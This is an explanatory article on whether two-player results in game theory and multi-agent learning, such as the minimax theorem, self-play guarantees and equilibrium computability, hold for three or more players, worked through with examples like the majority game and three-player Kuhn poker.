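# Do two-player results in multi-agent learning hold for more than two agents?

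## Games, learners and three ways to have more than two agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others do. Multi-agent learning is the study of participants, usually computer programs, that change their behaviour with experience in such situations. The best-known results in both fields concern two participants, but markets, fisheries and shared computer networks have many more. Whether a two-player result carries over to them depends partly on the meaning of "more than two", which can describe at least three different arrangements.

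### Games and equilibria

A game has *players*, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a number, the *payoff*, for every combination of actions. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses U_i(a_1, …, a_n) for player i's payoff in an n-player game, where a_j is player j's action. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a coin from the second if the sides match and pays the second a coin if they differ. A predictable player loses to an attentive one, so it makes sense to randomise. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, such as one half each for heads and tails.

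Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, which means the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A *general-sum* game has no such restriction, so agents may improve their own results without taking anything from others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this creates room for cooperation that a two-player zero-sum game lacks.

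A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independently chosen strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, since each choice then has an average payoff of zero.

Two looser concepts drop the requirement that players randomise independently, and let a shared signal coordinate them. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0. Suppose a referee picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both swerve, only the first dares, only the second dares) and privately tells each driver their own part. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 from daring rather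 than 6 from swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, and expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from daring. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the referee's lottery is a *correlated equilibrium*. Each driver averages 5, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* has to pass a weaker test. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) describes the test with such a referee. The player must decide whether to take part before seeing the recommendation, and a player who refuses plays one fixed action instead. In rock-paper-scissors, if the referee always recommends the same move to both players, each move a third of the time, every round is a tie. A player who ignores the referee and always plays the same move also averages zero, so the lottery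 passes the coarse test. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the other was told the same and can win with paper, so the lottery is not a correlated equilibrium. With only two actions per player, the two tests are equivalent. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

### Regret, learning rules and self-play

*Regret* is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose that over nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors an opponent plays rock five times and paper and scissors twice each, and the learner finishes with a score of −1. Always playing paper would have won five rounds, tied two and lost two, for a score of 3, so the learner's regret is 4.

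When every player's average regret shrinks towards zero, the record of play as a whole approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. If a referee draws one past round at random and recommends its moves to the players, a player who ignores the recommendation and always plays one action gains at most their average regret per round. So when regret is small, nobody can gain much by deviating. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025) gives the standard form of this result: if each player's total regret over T rounds is at most ε(T), the uniform mixture of the strategies from all rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order ε(T)/T. The result applies to the record of play, and the players' current strategies may still be changing.

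*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) defines a *learning rule* as a distribution from which the learner draws its first strategy and a procedure for adjusting the strategy after each encounter. The learners it studies are selfish and short-sighted. After an encounter, each one shifts its strategy slightly in whatever direction would have raised its own payoff against that partner.

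In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes training against the agent's past versions. In the simplest loop, the program fills every seat with its current strategy, plays a round, adjusts the strategy and repeats. If it starts out playing too much rock, so do its copies, and the adjustment moves it towards paper. The loop doesn't depend on how any outside opponent plays.

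### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| Own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, these are the most common values in the literature. A player earns 2 more by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation gives each 3. Taking turns exploiting each other gives each an average of 2.5, still less than 3. A game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate, is a *social dilemma*.

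Repeating the game changes the problem because players can respond to earlier moves. Researchers usually let the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, so that no round is known to be the last. McAvoy and colleagues use 0.9999, for an average of ten thousand rounds. The most famous strategy for the repeated game is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts how it won a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. That is more than the partner's 9 but less than half of the 30 that cooperation would have earned.

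Tit-for-tat is a *memory-one strategy*, a rule that chooses the next move from the outcome of the last round only. Any such strategy can be described by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible last round (both cooperated, only the opponent defected, only the player defected, both defected). For tit-for-tat, these are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, in that order. Raising the zeros slightly gives a more forgiving version. Memory-one strategies are popular because they cover a lot of behaviour and are easy to analyse, and much of the theory of reciprocity concerns them.

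### The public goods game

The standard social dilemma for a group is the *public goods game*. Each of n players either contributes 1 to a common pool or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a factor k and divides the result equally among all n players, contributors or not. If m players contribute, then relative to keeping everything

payoff of a contributor = km/n − 1,

payoff of a free-rider = km/n.

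Each contribution returns k/n to the person who made it, and economists call this fraction the *marginal per capita return*. When it is below 1, a selfish player keeps the money. The group as a whole gets k back for every 1 put in, so it gains from each contribution whenever k is above 1. The dilemma exists when k lies between 1 and n. With k = 2 and four players, a contributor gives up 1 to get back 0.5, while the other three receive 1.5 between them. With two players and k = 1.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma under another name. (If k stays fixed while the group grows, the return k/n shrinks, which complicates any comparison across group sizes.)

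Some authors use "social dilemma" more broadly. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* requires that players prefer their co-players to cooperate, that defectors earn more than cooperators in a mixed group, and that full cooperation beats full defection. These conditions also allow games in which defecting is sometimes a mistake. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, one cooperator is enough to provide the benefit, and a player who expects nobody else to cooperate should cooperate.

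### Three meanings of "more than two agents"

An *n-player game* is a single game, such as the public goods game, in which each player's payoff can depend on the actions of all n players at once. In a *population of pairs*, many agents play two-player games with changing partners. McAvoy and colleagues, for example, study 1,000 learners who meet at random, play a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, adjust their strategies and carry the new ones to the next partner. Every payoff in such a population comes from a two-player game, and the agents are connected through what they learned with earlier partners.

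The third arrangement is a network of two-player games. Its standard form is the *polymatrix game*, in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours. The usual definition, found for instance in *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023), also has the easily overlooked requirement that a player use the same action with every neighbour.

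Three agents are enough to show why the distinction matters. Let Ada, Ben and Cal share a pool with k = 2, and let a contribution be 6 coins to avoid fractions, so that each contribution pays 4 coins to each of the three. Alternatively, let each pair play its own game, in which cooperating means paying 1 coin to give the partner 4. These numbers make the two set-ups pay exactly the same as long as each agent treats both partners alike. They come apart when Cal defects and Ada wants to respond:

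| Situation | Ada | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate (pool or pairs) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cal defects (pool or pairs) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Ada responds by leaving the pool | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Ada responds to Cal only, in their pair game | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Either response costs Cal 4 coins. In the pool it also costs Ben 4 coins, although Ben did nothing wrong, and Ben may well stop contributing in turn. Ben may not even know whom to blame. In the games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, strategies written by language models see only how many others cooperated, so they can't tell a punisher from a free-rider. In the pair games, Ada and Ben can keep cooperating with each other while Ada refuses Cal. The same holds in a population of pairs, as long as Ada and Cal play several rounds when they meet, or meet again and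 recognise each other.

A polymatrix game is like the pool in this respect. If Ada must make one move for both neighbours, she can't refuse Cal without refusing Ben too, so the third row of the table applies. Experiments on networks differ in whether people must make the same move for all their neighbours. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* analyses a 2009 experiment in Madrid in which 169 students on a grid each chose one move for all eight neighbours. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) placed people on a ring and let them treat their two neighbours differently.

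Hauser and colleagues also had the same people play a public goods game, in groups of 39 on average, before each round of the pair games. When participants could see their neighbours' contributions to the pool, they withheld cooperation from low contributors in the pair games, and contributions held steady. When they could not see them, contributions declined. Both conditions had the same pool and the same ring, so the difference comes from being able to respond to a particular person's contribution.

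Group interactions cannot in general be reduced to pairwise ones, as Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) write in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. Their illustration, a three-member pool with a linear payoff, is a poor one, though. For a group of fixed size, the linear public goods payoff does split into pair games if each agent makes the same move in all of them, as the first two rows of the table show. A payoff with a threshold does not. Suppose a benefit arrives only if at least two of three players contribute. A free-rider then gains nothing from the first contributor and the whole benefit when the second joins, which no sum of separate pair payoffs can reproduce.

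### Why research concentrates on two players

*Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from reward by trial and error, has so far been used mainly for two-player strategic games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) teaches the whole subject through two-agent games. Opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what the others learn, was studied only with two agents until *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to groups of three to five.

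One reason is the size of the payoff table. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that a full table for n players needs one number per player for every combination of actions, or n times the product of the players' action counts. With ten actions each, two players need 200 numbers, three need 3,000 and ten need 100 billion. The table is much smaller when players are interchangeable, because only the number of players choosing each action matters. Five such players with three actions each have 21 distinct situations instead of 243. This reduction doesn't apply to games between agents with different roles.

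Two-player zero-sum games also have a theoretical advantage. The minimax theorem guarantees each player a certain value whatever the opponent does, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists this guarantee and the fast computation of solutions among the reasons these games were so tractable for early work. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions that they are also convenient to evaluate, because a researcher can simply check whether the program beat its opponent.

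Experiments with pairs also take less computation. If a language model has to choose every move, a 20-round game takes 40 queries for two agents and 5,120 for 256. Willis and colleagues ran groups of that size by having each model write its strategy once, as code. Researchers have still built strong programs for games with more than two players, including six-player poker and seven-player Diplomacy, but Ge and colleagues describe the theoretical support for those systems as limited.

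## What a third player does to the guarantees of zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out a good strategy without knowing anything about the opponent and be sure of a certain average result. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. With a third player, most of the guarantee disappears, even if the payoffs still add up to zero.

### The minimax theorem

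In a lopsided version of matching pennies, Ada wins 2 coins from Ben if both show heads and 1 coin if both show tails, and she pays him 1 coin if the sides differ. If Ada has to announce her mixed strategy before Ben chooses, she can play heads with probability 2/5 and average 1/5 of a coin whether Ben shows heads (2 × 2/5 − 3/5) or tails (−2/5 + 3/5). If Ben has to announce first, he can also play heads with probability 2/5, and Ada then averages 1/5 whichever side she shows. So neither of them does worse by announcing first.

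The theorem says that this holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for Ada's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and Ben plays y. Then

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is Ada's *maxmin value*, the most she can guarantee herself against any opponent. The right side is her *minmax value*, the lowest payoff Ben can hold her to when she responds optimally to his strategy. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, proves the equality by writing each side as a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The two programs are duals of each other, so they have the same optimum, called the *value* of the game.

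Three useful properties follow:

- Every Nash equilibrium gives Ada the same average payoff, the value.
- Equilibrium strategies are *interchangeable*. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y), so Ada and Ben don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play.
- An equilibrium strategy is safe. It earns at least the value against any opponent, including one who isn't playing an equilibrium.

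The choice between equilibria can still matter a little against weak opponents. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares the equilibria that two algorithms find in two-player Kuhn poker, a small card game in which the first player loses 1/18 of a chip on average when both sides play optimally. Their payoffs are the same against a perfect opponent and differ by less than 0.02 chips against opponents who fold or call too often.

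### The step that needs a single opponent

Suppose Ada and Ben are at an equilibrium worth v to Ada, and Ben switches to another strategy. His old strategy was a best reply, so he can't gain from the switch. Since the payoffs add up to zero, Ada can't lose from it. Her strategy therefore earns at least v whatever Ben does, which is the safety property.

The other two properties follow. Let (x′, y′) be another equilibrium, worth v′ to Ada. If Ada plays x and Ben plays y′, Ada gets at least v, because x is safe for her, and at most v′, because y′ is safe for Ben. So v is at most v′. The same argument with x′ and y shows that v′ is at most v, so the two are equal. The pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, because Ben can't push Ada below v when she plays x, and Ada can't get more than v when he plays y′.

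When a third player, Cal, joins the game, Ben still can't gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium, so Ada and Cal's combined payoff can't fall. But Ada's own payoff can. For example, Ben might lose 1 coin and Ada 5, while Cal gains 6. If Ben and Cal both change their strategies, the equilibrium gives Ada no protection at all, because its definition covers only one player deviating at a time.

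### Adding a player who does nothing

There is a simple construction which shows how little "zero-sum" means for three players. Take any two-player general-sum game and add a third player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The payoffs now add up to zero. The original players face the same choices as before, so the equilibria are the same too. Here is the result for the game of chicken from the previous section:

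| Outcome | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6 | 6 | −12 |
| Only driver 1 dares | 7 | 2 | −9 |
| Only driver 2 dares | 2 | 7 | −9 |
| Both dare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows are equilibria, and driver 1 gets 7 in one and 2 in the other, so the game has no single value. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and both get 0, so the strategies aren't interchangeable. Daring isn't safe either, since swerving guarantees a driver at least 2.

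Adding one player can make a game with any number of players zero-sum. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) uses a version of this method in which the extra player also chooses a subsidy. Cai, Candogan and colleagues point out in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum ones.

The guarantees also fail when all three players are active and have identical roles, so the failure is not limited to games made by adding a dummy player to a two-player game that already had the problem.

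### The majority game

Ada, Ben and Cal each choose 0 or 1. If all three match, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two who match get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this kind of game in the 1940s to show how different three-player games are from two-player games.

"Everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1" are both equilibria, because anyone who switches ends up alone and loses 1. In the only other equilibrium, all three toss fair coins independently. All three equilibria pay everyone 0, so this game still has a single value, but its equilibria are not interchangeable. If Ada follows the first equilibrium while Ben and Cal follow the second, she gets −1 and they get 1/2 each, although everyone is playing an equilibrium strategy.

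Suppose Ada plays 0 with probability p. If Ben and Cal both play 1, her average payoff is −p. If they both play 0, it is −(1 − p). If they differ, she is in the majority whatever she does. The most she can guarantee herself on average is −1/2, which she does by choosing p = 1/2. This maxmin value is half a coin less than her payoff in every equilibrium.

Her minmax value depends on whether Ben and Cal can coordinate. Suppose first that they randomise independently, and that Ada knows their probabilities and answers optimally. There are four possible pairs of moves, with these probabilities:

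- a: Ben plays 0 and Cal plays 1
- b: Ben plays 1 and Cal plays 0
- c: both play 0
- d: both play 1

Ada gets 1/2 whenever they differ. When they match, she loses 1 if she guessed wrong, so she should bet on the likelier match. Her average is then

(a + b)/2 − min(c, d).

If Ben plays 0 with probability y and Cal with probability z, then ab and cd both equal yz(1 − y)(1 − z). The smaller of c and d is at most √(cd) = √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, so Ada's average is never below 0. For example, if Ben and Cal each play 0 nine times out of ten, Ada plays 0 and averages 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

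If Ben and Cal share one coin toss, both playing 0 on heads and 1 on tails, then a and b are 0, c and d are 1/2, and Ada averages −1/2 whatever she does. The proof above relied on ab = cd, which fails when they share a coin.

This also shows where the minimax theorem fails. Two opponents who share a coin act as a single opponent choosing a lottery over pairs of moves. The theorem applies to that opponent, so −1/2 is both what Ada can secure and what the pair can hold her to. Independent opponents have fewer options. They can both play 0 or both play 1, but they can't produce an even mixture of the two, and the proof by linear programming needs such mixtures. Ada's maxmin value is the same whether or not her opponents share a coin, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) shows for n-player games in general. Once her probabilities are fixed, some definite pair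 of moves is as bad for her as any lottery, and her opponents can play that pair without a coin. So with more than two players, the maxmin value can be strictly below the minmax value for independent opponents, as *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) notes.

In *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) work out these quantities for several small games. Three of these games are below, with the first two scaled to the payoffs used here. In the minority game, the lone player wins 1 and the other two lose 1/2 each. In the last game, each player chooses one of three actions. If exactly two players match, each of them pays 1 to the third, and otherwise nobody pays.

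| Game | Ada can secure | Independent opponents can hold her to | Opponents with a shared coin can hold her to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Minority game | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Three-action odd-one-wins | −2/3 | −1/2 | −2/3 |

In each of these games, every player's payoff at the symmetric equilibrium is 0. The minority game is the worst for Ada in one respect, because her opponents can make her lose without flipping a coin. If Ben always plays 0 and Cal always plays 1, Ada always matches one of them and loses 1/2.

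The majority game probably exaggerates how much coordination matters. In 300 random symmetric three-player games with four actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, Buck and colleagues found that the shared coin was worth 0.12 to the opponents on average. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) reports that in random three-player games with many actions, a team that could coordinate earned only about 1.15 times as much as one that couldn't. However, Buck and colleagues also prove that a gap exists in a three-player model of guts, a real form of poker.

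In the majority game, Ada can guarantee only −1/2, while independent opponents can't force her below 0, and the theory includes no method for getting the difference. Buck and colleagues leave this as an open problem and wonder whether the answer is negotiation outside the game.

The same gap affects how researchers evaluate programs. In two-player zero-sum games, they can measure a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how far below the game's value a perfect opponent can push its payoff. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategy belongs to an equilibrium. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that this measure is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games. For more players, it uses a substitute that is zero when all the strategies together form an equilibrium. "Everyone plays 0" gets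 a perfect score on the substitute, but Ada can still lose a whole coin by playing 0 against opponents who don't all play 0.

### Securing an equal share

Since equilibrium strategies aren't safe, Ge and colleagues start from a more modest goal. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and prospects, a player should be able to get an *equal share* of the total payoff, which in a zero-sum game means averaging at least 0. They show that this is possible in every such game under two conditions on the opponents:

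1. All opponents use the same mixed strategy.
2. The opponents adapt only to a limited extent, and the learner adjusts to what they do.

The minority game shows why the opponents have to use the same strategy. If Ben always plays 0 and Cal always plays 1, Ada loses 1/2 every round, even though neither opponent adapts or coordinates with the other. Using the same strategy isn't enough if the opponents can adapt it too freely to Ada's. In the majority game, Ben and Cal can both play 1 whenever she is more likely to play 0, and both play 0 whenever she is more likely to play 1, so she can't secure more than −1/2.

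When both conditions hold, Ada can always average 0 by copying her opponents, because all players average 0 when they use the same strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game. Her best reply therefore earns at least 0. Against fixed opponents, she can find a good reply with *Hedge*, a standard low-regret learning rule that weights each action exponentially by the payoff it would have earned. Over T rounds, her shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of actions.

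If the opponents' common strategy drifts, Ada's result depends on V, the total amount the drift changes her payoffs over the T rounds. An adaptive version of Hedge keeps her average payoff within roughly (V/T)^(1/3) of what she would have earned by playing the best reply in every round. If the drift is faster, she can do better by copying one opponent's previous move, which keeps her within (V + 1)/T of an equal share. Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can substantially improve on either rate in the worst case.

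They also tested Hedge against three self-play recipes from earlier game-playing systems. The first starts from scratch, the second starts from a copy of the opponents' strategy, and the third also penalises the learner for straying from that copy. In the majority game, the opponents always played 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51, so the best reply is to play 1 every time. Hedge, which trained against these opponents, found that reply in all 100 runs, while the self-play variants settled on 0 in 42 to 52 per cent of runs. In self-play, the learner trains against copies of itself that change as it does, so once chance has pushed them all towards 0, playing 0 is the best reply to the copies.

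Gains and losses in that test were only about a hundredth of a coin per round. They were much larger in a 30-player game with actions A, B and C. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A 39.9 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, so the best reply was B. Hedge settled on B and earned 1 per game, while every self-play variant settled on C and lost 12.67 per game. This is probably because B does better while A is common, so in self-play all the copies move from A to B. A then becomes rare, which makes C the best action, and the copies move to C, but the real opponents did not make these shifts.

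In both games, the designers chose the opponents to make self-play fail, and the real systems add search and other techniques that the tests left out. So the experiments are good evidence that self-play has no general guarantee beyond two players, but only weak evidence about how well it does in any particular game. Hedge has no guarantee against hostile opponents either. In the majority game, its strategy of always playing 1 loses a full coin when both opponents play 0.

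### Moving money in three-player Kuhn poker

The majority game is artificial, and its equilibria all have the same payoffs. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a different problem in a small but recognisable card game.

The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ada, Ben and Cal each put one chip in the pot and get one card, and they act in that order. A player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, each of the others folds or calls by adding a chip. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins the pot.

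Szafron and colleagues derived a whole family of equilibria by hand. In all of them Ada checks first. Ben then sometimes bluffs, by betting with a 1 or a 2. Let β be the larger of his two bluffing probabilities, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The average results per hand are

Ada: −(1/2 + β)/24,

Ben: −(1/2)/24,

Cal: (1 + β)/24.

The 24 is the number of possible deals. Ben's result doesn't depend on β. He loses about 21 chips over 1,000 hands whether he bluffs or not. If he never bluffs, Ada also loses 21 and Cal wins 42. If he bluffs as much as the equilibria allow, Ada loses 31 and Cal wins 52. So Ben can move about 10 chips from Ada to Cal without changing his own result, and every bluffing rate between these two extremes also gives an equilibrium.

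This can't happen with two players, since anything that leaves Ben's payoff unchanged also leaves Ada's unchanged. With three, a player who is indifferent between two strategies can decide how the other two fare. This also gives Cal a reason to secretly offer Ben a few chips to choose the strategy that favors Cal. The effect doesn't seem peculiar to one game. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) found it in an even smaller version, if the pot is large enough.

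Ben can also lose more when the players follow different equilibria. In some equilibria in the family, he bluffs with the 1 but never with the 2, which is fine as long as Cal bets half of the time when holding the 1 after two checks. If Cal instead follows an equilibrium in which he never makes that bet, Ben's loss can rise from 21 to 31 chips per 1,000 hands. Ben can avoid this by bluffing equally often with the 1 and the 2. That protects him against every combination of strategies in the family, but isn't guaranteed to protect him against other strategies.

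### Opponents from one population

A reasonable reply is that most people who play poker online face strangers, not two conspirators who know their strategy. The site seats these strangers at random from a large pool of players whose habits change slowly.

Ge and colleagues show that such a pool comes close to meeting their first condition. If the site draws a player's n − 1 opponents at random from a pool of N people, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the player's average payoff is within 2(n − 2)²/N of what it would be against n − 1 copies of the pool's average strategy. For six players and a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0032. For a pool of ten it is 3.2, which is more than the whole range of payoffs, so the bound is uninformative for small pools. They also argue that a large pool meets the second condition, because its average strategy is unlikely to adapt quickly to one particular player.

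An equilibrium can be a good guide in this setting. If the people in the pool have had time to learn, and each is playing a best reply to the pool, then their average strategy is a mixture of best replies and so is itself a best reply to the pool. This makes it a symmetric equilibrium, at least approximately. A newcomer who plays it will average about 0 and can't do noticeably better. If there are several equilibria, watching a few hundred games may show which one to play.

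But the newcomer has to know something about the pool. Suppose that in the majority game 60 per cent of a large pool always plays 0 and 40 per cent always plays 1. Playing 0 earns an average of 0.08 per round. Two equilibrium strategies do worse: tossing a fair coin loses 0.02, and always playing 1 loses 0.12. The pool isn't at an equilibrium, so a newcomer does better by counting how people play than by solving the game. The argument also depends on random seating. If Ben and Cal can arrange to join Ada's table and use the same coin flip to choose their moves, they can hold her to an average of −1/2 per round, however well she knows the pool.

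## The difficulty of computing an equilibrium with two, three and many players

A player who wants to follow an equilibrium first has to find one. In two-player zero-sum games, a computer can do this by solving the two linear programs behind the minimax theorem in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Equilibria are much harder to compute in three-player games, but most of the difficulty already appears in two-player games with general-sum payoffs.

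### Two players with general-sum payoffs

In a general-sum game, Ben isn't trying to hurt Ada, so she can't find her equilibrium strategy by preparing for the worst. Instead, her probabilities have to make Ben indifferent between all the actions he uses, and his have to do the same for her. If we knew which actions each of them used, we could find the probabilities by solving linear equations. But a player with 50 actions could be using any of about 10^15 combinations of them.

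The Lemke-Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, moves from one combination to the next along a path that always ends at an equilibrium, but the path can be exponentially long. In 1991 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, *PPAD*, modelled on such paths. Its standard example is a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle has 2^n points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so they form separate lines and loops. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. One point is known to start a line, and the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist because a line through finitely many points has to stop somewhere. Following the arrows will find it, but with n = 100 that could take about 10^30 steps.

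A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a computer can quickly translate End of the Line into it, and *PPAD-complete* if a computer can also quickly translate the problem into End of the Line. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. Most researchers believe none exists, but this is unproved.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four or more players. Two teams then independently extended the result to three. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well. Researchers had reasons to hope that it would be easier, since two-player games have simpler equilibria and a key step in the earlier proofs didn't work for them.

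Computing an equilibrium is already hard in general-sum games with two players. In zero-sum games it is easy with two players but becomes hard with three, because the dummy player from the previous section turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum one.

### Equilibria without exact fractions

A two-player game with rational payoffs (whole numbers or fractions) always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, because these probabilities solve linear equations with rational coefficients. With three players, the equations contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and the solutions may be irrational.

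Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal each decide whether to enter a market. Staying out pays 0. Each has a main rival: Ben for Ada, Cal for Ben, and Ada for Cal. Entering pays 2 if the main rival stays out, −1 if only the main rival also enters, and −2 if all three enter. If Ben enters with probability y and Cal with probability z, Ada's average payoff from entering is

2(1 − y) − y(1 − z) − 2yz = 2 − 3y − yz.

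In equilibrium, no player always enters or always stays out. If Ben always enters, Ada stays out, so Cal enters, so Ben should have stayed out. Assuming that Ben always stays out leads to a similar contradiction. All three must therefore be indifferent between entering and staying out, which for Ada means y = 2/(3 + z). The other two conditions have the same form, and together they make all three probabilities equal. The common value p solves p² + 3p − 2 = 0, so p = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56. This is the game's only equilibrium, and p is irrational. Without the term for Cal, Ada's condition would be 2 − 3y = 0, and y would be the fraction 2/3.

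John Nash had already pointed out that a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria, and gave a simplified form of poker as an example (*Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, 2020).

This matters less if an approximate answer is good enough. When all three players enter with probability 0.56, nobody can gain more than 0.003 by deviating. The PPAD results for three or more players concern approximations of this kind. Requiring the strategies to also be close to a true equilibrium is stricter, because in some games strategies can be far from every equilibrium even though nobody can gain much by deviating. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class called FIXP for problems whose solutions may be irrational. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), the three-player problem is complete for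 FIXP, and approximating a true equilibrium is as hard as approximating the solution of any other problem in the class. For two players, even finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD.

### The price of accuracy

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we accept any strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Chen and colleagues also proved that the two-player problem is still PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink like a power of 1/n as the number of actions n grows. The problem is easier if ε is fixed, for example at 0.01.

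The reason is a sampling argument by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. If we draw roughly log(n)/ε² actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and each player then chooses evenly among the actions drawn, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. A computer can therefore find such an approximate equilibrium by searching through all small collections of actions, which takes *quasi-polynomial* time, n^(O(log n/ε²)). For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, which is too large to be practical but far smaller than 2^n, about 10^301. Similar algorithms exist for any fixed number of players.

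In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) showed that for some fixed ε, no algorithm can do much better even with two players. The result assumes the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", roughly that no method solves End of the Line much faster than checking the points one by one. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to prove that the ε² in the exponent is also essentially unavoidable when ε shrinks with the size of the game, so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent. Golowich's proof also relies on a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which OpenAI has since published a proof of.

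The original exponential time hypothesis is about a different problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved it. This doesn't undermine the results on equilibria, as Deng, Li and colleagues explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), because the new algorithms save only small factors in the exponent, and the PPAD version of the hypothesis already allows such savings.

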